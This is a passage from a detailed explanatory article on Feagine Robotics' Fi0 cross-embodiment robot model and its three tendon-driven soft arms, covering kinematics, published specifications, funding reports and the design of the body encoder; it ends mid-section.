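# Feagine's Fi0: an AI model meant to carry skills from one robot body to another

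## What Feagine announced in August 2026

Fi0 is an AI model for controlling robots. Feagine Robotics (擎羽科技), a young company in Shenzhen, announced it in August 2026 alongside three soft robot arms, the A01, A02 and A03. The name stands for "Foundation Intelligence Across Embodiments". Feagine wants a robot to keep its skills when its owner swaps its body for a different one, and Fi0 is the company's first model built for that purpose.

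The arms bend smoothly along their length, rather like tentacles, and have no elbows. Motors bend them by pulling and releasing cables, which engineers call tendons. The A01 has one bending segment, the A02 has two and the A03 has three, and each model is longer and stronger than the one before.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI presented the model and the arms on 12 August in *人形之外，擎羽把“身体”变成具身智能的新变量* (2026), carried by the portal NetEase (网易). Feagine Robotics followed on 13 August with an English press release, *Doctor Octopus Is Becoming Real* (2026). The two texts match almost paragraph for paragraph, so they are effectively one account, the company's own. Feagine's *Fi0* (2026), a technical article on what appears to be the company's website, describes the parts of the model at greater length but gives no figures.

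The arms and the model seem to be at different stages. Feagine says the arms are in volume production and claims they are the first family of tendon-driven soft arms to reach it. The release offers Fi0 to "researchers and developers". But *Feagine представила Fi0 — ИИ-модель, которая учится переносить навыки между разными роботами* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published three days later on the Russian technology site iXBT, found no information on whether anyone outside the company can use the model.

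### Why a new body breaks an old skill

A robot's body, or embodiment, is its physical make-up, including its structure, size, joints, sensors, gripper and motors. The software that drives it is a policy, a function a = f(o, g) that takes an observation o and a goal g and returns the robot's next action a. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but in current research they mostly train it on recordings of a robot doing the task.

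The body does not appear in the formula, although it affects both the input and the output. Suppose a policy has learned to turn camera images into motor commands on one arm. On a second arm, the camera is in a different place and different hardware blocks the view, so the images differ from those in training. The commands may not fit either. In the simplest scheme, a policy outputs one number for each degree of freedom (each independent way the robot can move), so a policy that outputs two numbers cannot drive an arm that needs six. Even when the count matches, the same number can have a different effect. Other things being equal, the same pull on a cable moves the tip of a long soft arm further than the tip of a short one.

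This is a common complaint in the field. *RDT2*, a 2026 paper on a robot model trained with more than 10,000 hours of human demonstrations, begins by noting that most systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware they were trained on, which makes adapting them to each new home or arm expensive.

The main response so far has been the robot foundation model, a large model that its makers train on many robot tasks and others then reuse or adapt. Physical Intelligence, an American company, sells access to such models. It says in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) that they greatly reduce the data and effort a new robot requires. Customers still upload their own data and fine-tune the model, continuing its training until its internal parameters suit their robot and task.

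A cross-embodiment model is one model meant to control robots with different bodies. This can be written by giving the function a third input, a = f(o, g, b), where b describes the body. Some transfer of this sort has already happened. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a new robot folding laundry, although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. The open question about Fi0 is therefore mainly how far skills can transfer, and whether they can transfer to bodies as unusual as Feagine's. Little published work on this covers soft arms. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, Junge and Hughes (2025) put a vision-language-action model (one that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions) on a soft continuum arm, and noted that until then researchers had deployed such models only on conventional jointed arms.

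Feagine also promises that Fi0 will be able to do tasks it did not learn in training. The company says a person can demonstrate such a task once, and the model will use the recording at inference time, when it is in use and its parameters stay fixed. It would not need retraining, which would change those parameters. A model could carry old skills to a new arm and still be poor at picking up new ones from a single demonstration, so success at one promise would not imply success at the other.

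### A cube, a bowl and two arms

Feagine gives the example of a robot that has to put a cube into a bowl, first with an A01 and then with an A03. The company says the task stays the same. The cube and the bowl have the same relation to each other, the robot still has to grasp the cube and later let go, the steps come in the same order, and success still means a cube in the bowl. The model has to work out again where the arm can reach, how many numbers make up a command, which path the arm takes, what shape it bends into on the way, and how everything moves as a result.

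Feagine gives the A01's length as 12 cm and the A03's as 50 cm. If the bowl stands 30 cm from the base of the arm, an A03 can pick up the cube, bend across and release it, perhaps curving around a cup that is in the way. An A01 bolted to the same spot cannot reach the bowl. It could do the job from a wheeled base, which is one of the uses Feagine proposes for it, but someone or something would have to drive the base between the grasp and the release. If the cube weighs 400 g, the A01 is unsuitable even with a wheeled base, because Feagine rates it for 200 g.

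So the task and the body are harder to separate than the example suggests. The order of the steps is supposed to carry over, yet the short arm needs an extra step. Feagine concedes something similar for robots with two arms, which may divide the work differently. The release also splits contact between the two, counting the logic of grasping and releasing among the things that stay and how the robot makes contact among the things that change. A sensible reading is that the shared part consists of coarse rules, such as holding the cube before lifting it and letting go above the bowl, and that everything finer depends on the body.

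The hard part seems to be choosing how coarse the description should be. A very coarse description adds little to the sentence "put the cube in the bowl", which any model that accepts language can already take as input. If the description is very fine, it includes habits specific to the first body, such as an angle of approach that suits a human hand but not a soft arm. Fi0 is useful only if some level in between is detailed enough to help and general enough to apply to other bodies. Feagine is relying on a model to find that level from data.

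### The company

Peng Rui (彭锐) founded Feagine in March 2025. He holds a doctorate in robotics from the University of Hong Kong and previously worked as an embedded-systems engineer at the drone maker DJI. Many of his papers are about the kind of arms the company now makes, including a 2024 paper on a tendon-driven continuum arm that estimates its own shape with several motion sensors and a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications* on a soft arm carried by a flying robot. Judging by their titles, none of his papers is about foundation models, so his record lends more support to the arms than to Fi0. The relevant experience for Fi0 would have to come from others on the team. Feagine says its staff come from places including Stanford, Tsinghua, Columbia, Cornell and DJI, but does not say who built the model.

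Besides the arms, Feagine offers a wearable device that records what a person sees and does, and data made from such recordings. All three are part of one plan, in which people's demonstrations train the model and the model makes the arms more useful.

Reports of the company's funding do not agree with one another. 投中网's *擎羽科技完成 Pre-A 轮融资* (2026) (投中网 is the investment news service ChinaVenture) announced on 29 June that Shunwei Capital and 5Y Capital had together invested in a "Pre-A" round, an early stage of venture funding. It called this the third round in half a year, after money from Dexun, Oriental Fortune and others. A day later came 钛媒体's *29岁香港博士入局具身智能，一年时间融资四轮*, from the business site TMTPost. It reports the same Pre-A round by the same two investors and puts the total at four rounds. But the four that it then lists are these:

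- a seed round from MiraclePlus in July 2025
- an angel round led by Dexun in January 2026
- an "angel+" round led by Oriental Fortune in March 2026
- a Pre-A round led by Dexun, also in March 2026

The list doesn't include Shunwei and 5Y. Either there were five rounds, or the two descriptions of a Pre-A round refer to the same one, perhaps because Dexun led the first part of it or perhaps by mistake. The second explanation fits the other report better, since a seed round in 2025 and three rounds in the first half of 2026 make four. Both reports agree that Shunwei and 5Y invested together in a Pre-A round that the company announced in June 2026, and that Dexun and Oriental Fortune had invested earlier. Neither report gives an amount.

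Six weeks before the launch, the TMTPost article described a plan for the model to output only an intention and a path for the tip of the arm, both independent of the hardware. Each robot's own controller would translate these into motor commands. In the August texts, the model itself receives a description of the body and generates actions to suit it. These may be two layers of one system, or the design may have changed. Feagine has not explained which. TMTPost also wrote that running the same model directly on different hardware was clearly the harder goal, and that no third party had publicly verified it.

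### Does a general robot need a human shape?

Feagine's announcement includes a wider argument about what robots should look like. Much of the money in robotics has gone to humanoids because, as QbitAI explains, people have built the world to fit their own bodies. A robot with legs can climb stairs, arms of human length can cover a workbench, and hands can pick up the tools already there. In principle, such a robot could start work in a factory, shop or home without changes to the building.

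Feagine objects that, to be this general, a single humanoid has to keep its balance, coordinate many joints, handle objects with skill, avoid hurting anyone, save energy and cope with unfamiliar places, all at once. It argues that a simpler body might do a narrower job better. The company cites the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who, in Feagine's paraphrase, said on a podcast in July that the human body evolved for open, unstructured surroundings, and that a creature that only climbed trees would not evolve one. The argument applies only to jobs with clear limits, so it does not rule out humanoids for jobs whose limits are unclear.

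The release does not mention that humanoids may also have an advantage in learning from data. People are the largest source of examples of skilled physical work, and a robot shaped like a person can probably copy them with less translation. *Ψ₀* (Wei, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model for humanoids that first learns from a large collection of first-person human video. The EgoHumanoid-V2 project, on the research group OpenDriveLab's *Embodied AI* page, also uses first-person demonstrations to teach humanoids whole-body skills. Feagine wants to learn from first-person recordings too, but its arms are much less like human arms, so more of each recording needs the kind of abstraction required in the cube example. Scale may also favour humanoids, because many identical robots can pool their experience without a cross-embodiment model. Xinhua (2026) reports that one Chinese maker,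 AgiBot, is building humanoids in quantity and took 39 percent of the world market in 2025.

Feagine says it is not arguing against humanoids. It expects a market with many kinds of body, each efficient at its own work, with a shared model providing generality. The variety of bodies is easy to believe, since industry already uses many specialised machines. The shared model depends on Fi0, or something like it, working. If knowledge does not carry across bodies, every specialised robot needs its own data and training, and one standard body becomes more attractive. The argument about body shape is therefore a reason to want Fi0 to work, but gives no independent reason to think it does. Humanoid makers might also want it to work, since their own robots differ from one another in joints, hands and sensors.

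### Fi0 in outline

As Feagine describes it, Fi0 takes in an instruction in words, camera images, information about the state of the surroundings, a description of the robot's body and, for an unfamiliar task, a recording of one human demonstration, which the company calls the skill context. The Skill Encoder turns the demonstration into tokens, the units of data the model works with, that describe the task. The Cross-view World Encoder combines views from cameras in different places into one description of the scene. Fi0 converts the description of the body, called the Embodiment Graph, into Body Tokens. It uses these representations to generate several candidate actions for the robot, and the World Dynamics Model (WDM) predicts what each would cause. Multi-Objective Action-World Assessment (MAWA) scores the predictions on progress, chance of success, physical risk and the model's own uncertainty.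 Fi0 then outputs the robot's next action. Feagine published no test results with the launch, so Darth Sahara called Fi0 a declared architecture rather than a demonstrated ability to transfer skills.

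## The three soft arms and how they move

Engineers call arms like Feagine's continuum arms. In an overview of the field, Walker, Bergeles and colleagues trace the idea to snakes, trunks and tendrils, and describe these robots as having a compliant backbone that can bend continuously.

### From motor to tip

The launch release does not describe the inside of the arms. Peng Rui, the company's founder, has however published a detailed design for a similar arm from his time at the University of Hong Kong. Peng, Wang and colleagues, in *A dexterous and compliant aerial continuum manipulator for cluttered and constrained environments*, describe an arm with four cables in each segment, spaced evenly around the backbone. It moves as follows:

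1. A motor at the base turns a reel. Two cables from opposite sides of the segment wrap around the reel in opposite directions, so the reel takes in one cable and lets out the same length of the other.
2. The shortened cable pulls on its side of a disc at the far end of the segment. The backbone bends but hardly compresses, so it curves towards that side.
3. The end of the segment moves sideways and tilts, and everything beyond it moves too.

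A second motor does the same with the other two cables, at right angles to the first pair. Together the motors can bend the segment in any direction, which gives it two degrees of freedom: how far it bends and which way. It cannot twist about its own axis. Some older designs used four motors per segment, one for each cable. Peng and colleagues used two and put all the motors at the base, because motors make up most of an arm's weight and a light arm takes less effort to move.

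The length of cable the motor must take in is rθ, where r is the distance from the cable to the centre of the backbone and θ is the bending angle in radians. If r is 15 mm (an assumed value), a bend of 90°, or 1.57 radians, takes about 24 mm of cable. This length doesn't depend on the length of the segment, so the same 24 mm bends a 12 cm segment and a 24 cm segment by 90°, but the tip of the longer one travels twice as far.

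### Where the tip ends up

To calculate the position of the tip, engineers usually assume that each segment bends into an arc of a circle. They call this the constant-curvature model. An arc of length L that turns through an angle θ belongs to a circle of radius L/θ, so the tip of the segment ends up at

- sideways: (L/θ)(1 − cos θ)
- forward: (L/θ) sin θ

where "forward" is the direction in which the segment points when straight.

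The A02 is 30 cm long and has two segments. Suppose each is 15 cm (the release doesn't give the split). If the first segment bends 90°, L/θ is 15/1.57, or about 9.5 cm. Since cos 90° is 0 and sin 90° is 1, the segment's tip is 9.5 cm sideways and 9.5 cm forward, and it points sideways. If the second segment then bends 90° back the other way, it adds the same distances again. The arm forms an S, with its tip 19.1 cm sideways and 19.1 cm forward, pointing forward again.

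A single 30 cm segment could reach the same spot. Bent by 90°, its tip would also be 19.1 cm sideways and 19.1 cm forward, but it would point sideways. Dividing the formula for the sideways distance by the one for the forward distance gives sideways/forward = tan(θ/2), so the straight line from the base to the tip leans at half the angle at which the tip points. With one segment, the position of the tip therefore determines its direction. A gripper on such an arm can come down on a cube from directly above only if the cube is straight below the base. With a second segment, it can also do this when the cube is off to one side.

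The A01 has one segment and two degrees of freedom, so its tip can only reach points on a curved surface, roughly a dome. To reach any other point, the arm's base has to move. If all 12 cm of the arm bends, the tip can move at most 8.7 cm to the side, at a bend of about 134°. These limits explain why Feagine suggests mounting the arm on something mobile.

A second segment brings the total to four numbers, one more than it takes to set the tip's position, so the arm can reach many points in more than one shape. A third segment brings the total to six, the number needed to specify both a position and an orientation. The tip can still point in more directions at some places than at others. For their three-segment arm, Peng and colleagues calculated a "dexterity rate", the share of a full circle of directions in which the tip can point when it is at a given place. The rate was 37.8, 64.3 and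 85.4 percent at three sample points. They prefer to plan movements through places where the rate is at least half, since the arm has more shapes to choose from there.

### The published specifications

The figures in the table come from the press release and from Feagine's product page for the A01. "Not given" means the figure is not in the release.

| | A01 | A02 | A03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible segments | 1 | 2 | 3 |
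| Degrees of freedom | 2 | 4 | 6+1 |
| Length | 12 cm | 30 cm | 50 cm |
| Weight | 750 g | not given | not given |
| Payload | 200 g | 400 g | 600 g |
| Top speed | not given | 0.78 m/s | 1.17 m/s |
| Programming | ROS 1, ROS 2, Python, C++ | ROS 1, ROS 2, Python, C++ | ROS 1, ROS 2, Python, C++ |
| Graphical interface | not given | yes | yes |
| Simulation | not given | MuJoCo, SAPIEN | MuJoCo, SAPIEN |

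ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot. MuJoCo and SAPIEN are physics simulators, in which a user can try a movement before running it on the real arm. According to Feagine, the A01 also has hand-guiding, which normally means a person can push the arm through a movement by hand.

The release does not explain the "+1" in the A03's "6+1". Three segments with two degrees of freedom each account for the six, so the seventh must come from another part. A gripper is the most likely candidate, because other makers count that way. Waveshare's *RoArm-M2-GA*, a small desktop arm, has "3+1 (gripper)" degrees of freedom, and Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* lists "6 + gripper" for the Spot robot's arm. The "+1" could also be a joint that rotates the tip or the base, which would be useful on an arm that cannot twist. If it is a gripper,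 the A01 and A02, which have no "+1", presumably come without one and need an attachment for the cube-and-bowl task.

The release does not specify the maximum bend of each segment, how accurately the tip returns to a position, how stiff the arms are, how long the cables last, or the posture in which the arms can carry their rated payload. Holding the A03's 600 g payload straight out at 50 cm puts a turning force of about 2.9 newton-metres on the base of the arm, while the same load hanging straight down puts almost none on it. For the A01, with 200 g at 12 cm, the outstretched figure is about 0.24 newton-metres. If both ratings hold for an outstretched arm, the A03's base has to resist about twelve times as much turning force as the A01's, for three times the payload.

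### Why control is hard

The constant-curvature model treats the cables as ideal and the arm as weightless. Real arms depart from it in several ways.

Even with ideal cables, the segments affect each other, because the cables of the outer segments run through the inner ones. Suppose the first segment of an A02 bends 90° to the left while the motors for the second hold still. The second segment's left-hand cable now takes a shorter path through the first segment, which leaves more of its length in the second, so the second segment bends 90° to the right. The arm therefore forms the S in the example above when only the first segment's motor moves, assuming that Feagine routes its cables as Peng's group did. To keep the second segment straight, its own motor has to take in as much cable as the first segment's motor does. The equations of Peng and colleagues subtract the effect of the preceding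 segment, which is easy enough as long as the motors' readings match what the cables are doing.

Because of friction, the motor's position doesn't fully determine the arm's shape. A cable in a bent arm rubs against its guides, so less of the motor's pull reaches the far end. When the motor reverses, the friction reverses too, and the same motor position can give one shape as the arm bends and another as it straightens. Engineers call this hysteresis. Singh (2026), in *Why Continuum Robots Are So Difficult to Control*, lists friction, hysteresis and the variety of designs as obstacles. The variety is a particular problem for Fi0 because a correction worked out for one soft arm may be wrong for the next.

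Cables can also go slack, which Peng and colleagues say happens frequently when the tension changes a lot. The motor then has to wind in the loose cable before the arm moves, and until then the motor's position indicates little about the arm's shape.

A soft arm also sags under its own weight and whatever it carries, and a sagging segment no longer forms an arc of a circle. For a plain elastic beam with a weight at its tip, the sag grows with the cube of the length, so a 50 cm beam droops about 72 times as far as a 12 cm beam of the same thickness and material. Tight cables resist some of this, and a maker can build a longer arm thicker, but longer arms are still harder to keep in shape. *Improving the kinematic accuracy of a collaborative continuum robot by using flexure-hinges* also attributes the low accuracy of most continuum robots under heavy loads mainly to their slender, soft structure.

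According to 钛媒体, Feagine's answer is a compact drive module of its own design and a detailed simulation of the soft body. The module combines the motor, the reduction gear and a device that compensates for changes in cable tension. The article says that cable-driven arms, an old idea, had stayed in laboratories for lack of such a module. Engineers adjust the simulation's parameters to match a small amount of data from a real arm, then transfer the resulting control to the hardware. The article gives a success rate of over 95 percent but doesn't specify the tasks.

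This approach makes sense for errors that stay the same from day to day, such as those from the typical stiffness of a backbone or the usual friction in its guides. It is less suited to errors that change, because the simulation can't account for the weight of a cup the arm has just picked up or how much a cable has worn since the last calibration. To correct for these, the arm needs to sense its own shape as it works. Feagine says Fi0 takes the body's real-time shape into account, among other things, but doesn't specify in the release which sensors measure it.

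### Peng's flying arm

The best public evidence on how well such an arm can work comes from Peng's own paper on the Aerial Elephant Trunk, a small four-rotor drone with a three-segment cable-driven arm underneath. The University of Hong Kong suggested using it to clear debris at disaster sites, remove objects from high-voltage lines and maintain bridges.

Other groups had already put continuum arms on drones. *A Modular Continuum Manipulator for Aerial Manipulation and Perching* (2022), for instance, presents a light cable-driven arm that fits several types of drone. Peng and colleagues argue that earlier designs made large compromises, either having a single segment or leaving the motors on the ground. Their arm has three segments, and the drone carries all six motors. The whole machine weighs 1.8 kg. The arm is 63 cm long, and its moving part weighs 155 g. *Tilt-X* (2026), a design for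 a flying arm that can also tilt and extend, cites the work.

The group tested each segment until its cables reached their tension limit. The three segments bent by up to 105°, 120° and 132°, at up to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.7 radians per second. These results make the A03's advertised speed of 1.17 m/s believable. In the constant-curvature model, the tip of a straight 50 cm arm moves at about 1.2 m/s when its three equal segments all start bending the same way at such rates. The A02's advertised 0.78 m/s would require faster bending, about 2.6 radians per second from each of its two segments. The prototype did not reach that rate, but a product with stronger motors plausibly could.

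To test the arm's strength, the researchers had it hold itself straight while they added weight at the tip. With up to 0.75 kg, the discs at the ends of the segments stayed within 2° of their positions. Above 0.8 kg, the arm clearly deformed. The arm was apparently hanging down, so the weight mostly pulled along its length, which is much easier to withstand than the same weight held out to the side.

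They also checked the constant-curvature model's estimates of the arm's shape against motion sensors on the end discs. With all three segments moving at random, the average errors were 2.2°, 5.6° and 1.6°. In nine poses, the similarity between the estimated and real curvature ranged from 81.7 to 97.2 percent, and the researchers attributed the variation to the arm's weight. An error of 5.6° at the end of the second segment moves the end of a straight 21 cm third segment by about 2 cm, which may be acceptable for wrapping around a pipe but is large for picking up a small cube.

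In a separate test, the tip followed moving targets with position errors of 0.5 to 3 cm. The group estimated the tip's position from the cable lengths, using the same kind of model, and did not measure it independently. The reported errors are therefore the distances between the targets and the estimated positions, and the true errors would also include any error in the estimates.

The arm picked up objects by winding itself around them, like an elephant's trunk. The researchers tried eight objects five times each:

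| Object | Weight | Successes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 141 g | 4 |
| Pillow | 350 g | 5 |
| Tools | 360 g | 3 |
| Bag | 521 g | 5 |
| White cylinder | 556 g | 5 |
| Robot arm | 727 g | 5 |
| Hand drill | 1,136 g | 3 |
| Drone | 1,188 g | 2 |

It succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts. Weight alone does not explain the failures, since it failed more often with the set of tools than with a robot arm twice as heavy. There were too few attempts to conclude much about any one object.

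In flight, the machine threaded its arm through bent pipes with a radius of 6 cm. It also reached into boxes through holes with a radius of 5 cm and picked up objects with a magnet on its tip. A person guided these movements, and also guided the machine when it wound itself around objects. In two other tasks, the machine received only a few points to pass through and planned the rest itself. It traced the letters ARCLAB in the air, and it passed through a ring 24 cm across in 25 seconds, while a human operator needed more than a minute.

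The controllers in the paper use explicit equations and no learned model. The paper leaves detecting and recognising objects to future work.

### Five times its own weight?

钛媒体 reported in June that Feagine's arms have a load-to-weight ratio of 5:1 and that a single joint can bear 35 kg. But the A01's published figures give a ratio of only about 0.27:1, since it weighs 750 g and carries 200 g. At 5:1 it would carry 3.75 kg.

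Makers sometimes quote a peak load that an arm can manage only briefly or in a favourable position. Boston Dynamics says Spot's 8 kg arm can lift up to 11 kg, but only 5 kg continuously when it reaches out half a metre. That peak is 2.2 times the continuous load. Feagine's peak would have to be almost nineteen times its continuous load, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that the 5:1 ratio leaves out the motors. Peng and colleagues left them out in their paper, dividing 1,200 g by the 155 g of the arm's moving part to get a payload ratio of 7.74. Including the six 20 g motors lowers that to about 4.4, still without the reels and the frame. If Feagine's arms weigh as much per centimetre as that prototype, the moving parts of the A01, A02 and A03 weigh roughly 30, 74 and 123 g. Their rated payloads would then be 6.8, 5.4 and 4.9 times those weights, close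 to the advertised figure. This is only a guess, since the production arms may well be heavier, but it would mean that both ratios apply to the same hardware. A small mobile robot fitted with an A01 has to carry the motors too, so the useful ratio for that customer is 0.27:1.

The tip could not lift 35 kg, so the figure may refer to force inside the arm. A cable 15 mm from the centre of the backbone has to pull with about 196 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kg, to hold 600 g straight out at 50 cm. Cables and joints in such an arm must therefore withstand forces far above the payload, and 35 kg would be a sensible limit for them.

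### The first production family?

In the claim by Feagine Robotics to "the first tendon-driven soft manipulator family delivered in standardized volume production", each qualification rules out some competitors.

Cable-driven continuum arms were on sale long before Feagine's. The British company OC Robotics sold snake-like arms, driven by wire ropes, for work in nuclear plants and aircraft factories, and GE Aviation bought the company in 2017. The flexure-hinge paper also mentions single continuum arms as common tools for inspecting jet engines and for minimally invasive surgery. Feagine could reply that OC Robotics made its arms from rigid links and built them largely to order, or that surgical instruments are not general-purpose manipulators. With these qualifications the claim may be true, but it then covers only a narrow product category and is weak evidence that the technology is new.

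"Volume production" is harder to assess, because the release doesn't say how many arms have been made or delivered. Six weeks earlier, 钛媒体 had written that all three parts of Feagine's plan were still in a validation phase, and named the consistency of mass-produced hardware as one of the open questions. The release describes turning a laboratory instrument into a robot body that customers can deploy directly, but the product pages address a smaller market. They place the A02 in Feagine's "Edu family", for teaching and laboratory work, and present the A03 as a subject for research on modelling and control. The arms could serve both markets, but the product pages suggest that the first buyers will mostly be researchers.

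### Safety around people

Feagine says that the A01 offers "inherently safe contact", and the release argues more generally that soft bodies reduce the risk from rigid collisions. There is good reason to expect some benefit, because placing the motors at the base keeps the moving part light, and a flexible arm gives way when it meets something. But as Darth Sahara noted, Feagine has not published safety data, so for now only this physical reasoning supports the claim.

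A 600 g load moving at the A03's top speed of 1.17 m/s has about 0.4 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 0.6 × 1.17²), the same as if it had fallen 7 cm. Someone hit by a bag of rice of that weight at that speed would probably not be hurt. The arm's own moving parts add to the energy, but Feagine has not published their mass.

The force of a collision depends on the stiffness of the contact as well as the energy. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is v√(km), where v is the speed and m the moving mass. For the 600 g load at full speed, a soft contact of 1,000 newtons per metre gives about 29 newtons, and a contact 100 times stiffer gives about 290 newtons. (Both stiffnesses are assumed, to show the range.) The actual stiffness depends on what touches the person. If the side of the arm hits them, its softness reduces the peak force. If a metal tool at the tip hits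 them, the contact is as stiff as metal against skin and bone, and the flexible arm behind it does little to soften the first blow. A sharp or hot load can injure someone at almost any speed.

The motors may keep pulling after the first contact, so a hand caught between the arm and a table could come under steady pressure even if the collision was mild. Peng's prototype could wind itself around a 1.1 kg drill, which suggests that a similar arm could also close around a wrist. Whether it would let go depends on its sensors and controller, and the release does not describe how either would respond.

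## How Fi0 takes the robot's body into account

Setting the bend of an A01 takes two numbers and setting that of an A03 takes at least six, and a cable pull that suits one arm may be wrong for the other. For one model to control both, some part of the system has to account for these differences. Engineers can give each robot a label, have the model produce output that every robot can use, or give the model a description of the body. Feagine takes the last approach in its August texts.

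### Labels, shared paths and descriptions

A label, or robot ID, adds one input i to the policy, so that a = f(o, g, i), where, for example, i = 1 for an A01 and i = 2 for an A02. During training, the model learns what to do for each value of i. This can work well for robots in the training data. For a new robot the label carries no information, since i = 4 could equally stand for a longer soft arm or a forklift, so the owner has to record data on the new robot and continue the training. Feagine Robotics raises this objection in the launch release, saying that a label doesn't explain why an A01 is like an A02, or how one more segment changes the arm's reach.

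The release calls robot IDs "the usual approach", which is only partly fair. *ACE-Ego-0* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes models for often handling differences in structure through dataset labels or learned codes. X-VLA, a 2025 model, uses learned codes. It has a separate set of trained numbers for each data source, and a new robot needs a new set. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) adds that a new body usually requires fine-tuning a new "action head", the last part of the network, which produces the commands. But *ACE-Ego-0* also lists shared action formats as an established method, so not all of Feagine's competitors use labels.

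In a shared action space, the model's output means the same thing on every robot. A common choice is a path for the gripper, which specifies its position, its orientation and how far it should open. Each robot's controller then works out the joint angles or cable lengths. A new robot that can follow the path needs only a controller to start work, without any new training.

An A01 mostly can't follow paths such as a straight descent onto a cube, because its tip stays on a dome-shaped surface. If the model outputs such a path, the arm's controller can only pick the nearest points on that surface, and the path doesn't indicate which errors would spoil the grasp. An A03 can follow many such paths, but a fully specified gripper pose uses up all six of its bending degrees of freedom. The controller can then choose from at most a few separate shapes, so the arm loses much of its advertised ability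 to curve around obstacles.

The shared format can be something other than a gripper path. *LAP* (2026) has a model predict movements in ordinary language. On single-arm robots it had not been trained on, the model did roughly 30 percentage points better than models using earlier action formats. *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a learned code shared by four different robot hands. Its transfer tests held out some tasks for each hand and trained on the rest, so the model had already trained on every hand. This resembles Feagine's cube example if the A03 is already in the training data, but it is easier than moving to a new arm.

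A shared format also doesn't guarantee transfer. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the released LAP model on an OpenYAM, a small jointed arm, with an unfamiliar gripper. The model failed in all 20 attempts, although it had reportedly succeeded 30 percent of the time on a closely related arm.

The model takes a description of the robot's body as input, so it can change what it attempts as well as how the arm carries it out. The owner of a new robot fills in the description, perhaps from the design files. The model can then act sensibly if it has learned from other bodies how each entry affects the result. It is likely to fail if the description omits something important, such as friction in the cables, or if the new body is too different from those in training.

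### From the Embodiment Graph to Body Tokens

A policy of this kind can be written as

π(action | observation, task, body)

which means the probability of each action given what the robot observes, what it has to do and what body it has. It is the function a = f(o, g, b) from earlier, except that it can give several actions a reasonable probability. Fi0 needs this, because it is supposed to generate several candidates.

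Fi0's description of the body is the Embodiment Graph. A graph here is a set of nodes with links between them. Feagine Robotics names the kinds of information it contains, and the entries for an A03 might look like this (the examples are illustrations):

- topology: a base, three segments in a row and a tip
- segments, scale and morphology: the number of segments, their lengths and thicknesses
- sensing: the position of each camera and shape sensor
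- actuation: the cables, the motors and their limits
- dynamic state: how far each segment is bending now, and in which direction

Feagine also includes the end effector, meaning the gripper or tool at the tip. A neural network called the Graph Encoder turns the graph into Body Tokens, which Fi0 uses alongside the tokens for language, images and skill. The Body Tokens affect both the actions Fi0 generates and the results it predicts for those actions.

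Feagine has published no equations for the encoder. Many graph networks use a method called message passing, in which each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. A generic update is

new h(i) = U( h(i), sum of M( h(j) ) over all neighbours j )

where h(i) is the list of numbers at node i, and M and U are small networks that the model learns. The following illustration replaces the list with a single number. Segments start at 1 and the base and tip at 0. M halves a neighbour's number, and U adds the result to the node's own.

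| | Base | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment, start | 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – | – | 0.5 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1.5 | – | – | 1 |
| Three segments, start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After round 2 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

The same M and U work on both arms because messages can be added up over any number of neighbours. After one round, the tip's value is 0.5 on both arms, since it has received a message only from the segment next to it. After two rounds, its values on the two arms are 1 and 1.25, so the value now depends on the arm. In a longer chain, getting information from the base to the tip takes more rounds or a direct connection between distant nodes.

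Segments 1 and 3 of the longer arm end up with the same value. In a real encoder this would be a serious mistake, because segment 1 has to carry the other two segments, while segment 3 carries only the tip. The graph therefore also has to mark which end is the base. In a real encoder each node would hold many numbers, including its type, length and current bend, and the final list at each node could serve as one Body Token. An A03 would then have more tokens than an A01, which a network that accepts inputs of any length can handle.

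### How many numbers come out?

A model that accepts flexible input still needs a way to vary its output. The release says the "dimensionality of the action" has to change with the body, but neither it nor the technical article explains how Fi0 changes it. This is the largest gap in the description, and published models handle the problem in different ways.

Fan and colleagues give every robot the same 12 output slots and ignore the ones a robot doesn't need. They line up the slots at the gripper end, so that the joint nearest the gripper has about the same slot on every arm. Feagine's arms would need only seven slots, of which an A01 would use two. The A01's only segment would share its slots with the A03's last segment if the arms were lined up from the tip, or with the A03's first segment, which moves the whole arm, if they were lined up from the base. Because the A01's segment is both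 first and last, either arrangement would match it with a segment that is only partly comparable.

Another method fits a chain of similar segments better. The policy in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) first combines the readings from all the joints into a summary of the whole robot. For each joint, a single shared decoder then takes this summary and a description of the joint and outputs one number, so a robot with more joints gets more numbers. On Feagine's arms, the decoder would run twice per segment, which means two, four and six times for arms with one, two and three segments, plus once more for the A03's extra degree of freedom.

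Feagine could also have given each arm its own action head. That would be easy to build for three products, but every new arm would need a new head and data to train it, which brings back the main weakness of the robot ID. This choice strongly affects how much the Embodiment Graph can help with an unseen arm.

Feagine also does not explain what the output numbers represent. They could be cable lengths, cable tensions, bending angles or tip positions. If they are tensions, the model would have to handle much of the friction and slack in the cables, whereas a lower controller would handle most of that if they are bending angles. Feagine expects Fi0 to work on robots other than its own arms, but does not explain who prepares the graph for another maker's robot.

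### A body that changes shape during the task

Rigid arms also change their pose, but their links keep the same lengths and sensors at the joints measure the angles between them, so a computer can work out where every part is. At each update, Fan and colleagues calculate the position and direction of every joint as seen from each camera, which shows the model how the arm is positioned relative to the objects on the table.

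For a soft arm, the motor readings aren't enough, because friction, slack and sagging all affect its shape. Suppose an A03 reaches across a table with an empty gripper and picks up a 400 g cube. Its length, segments and cables are the same as before, but it now hangs lower, and the same pull on a cable no longer brings the tip to the same place. A description from the start of the task would be out of date. It helps to split the body into a fixed part c and a state s that changes with time t:

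π(action at time t | observation at t, task, c, s at t)

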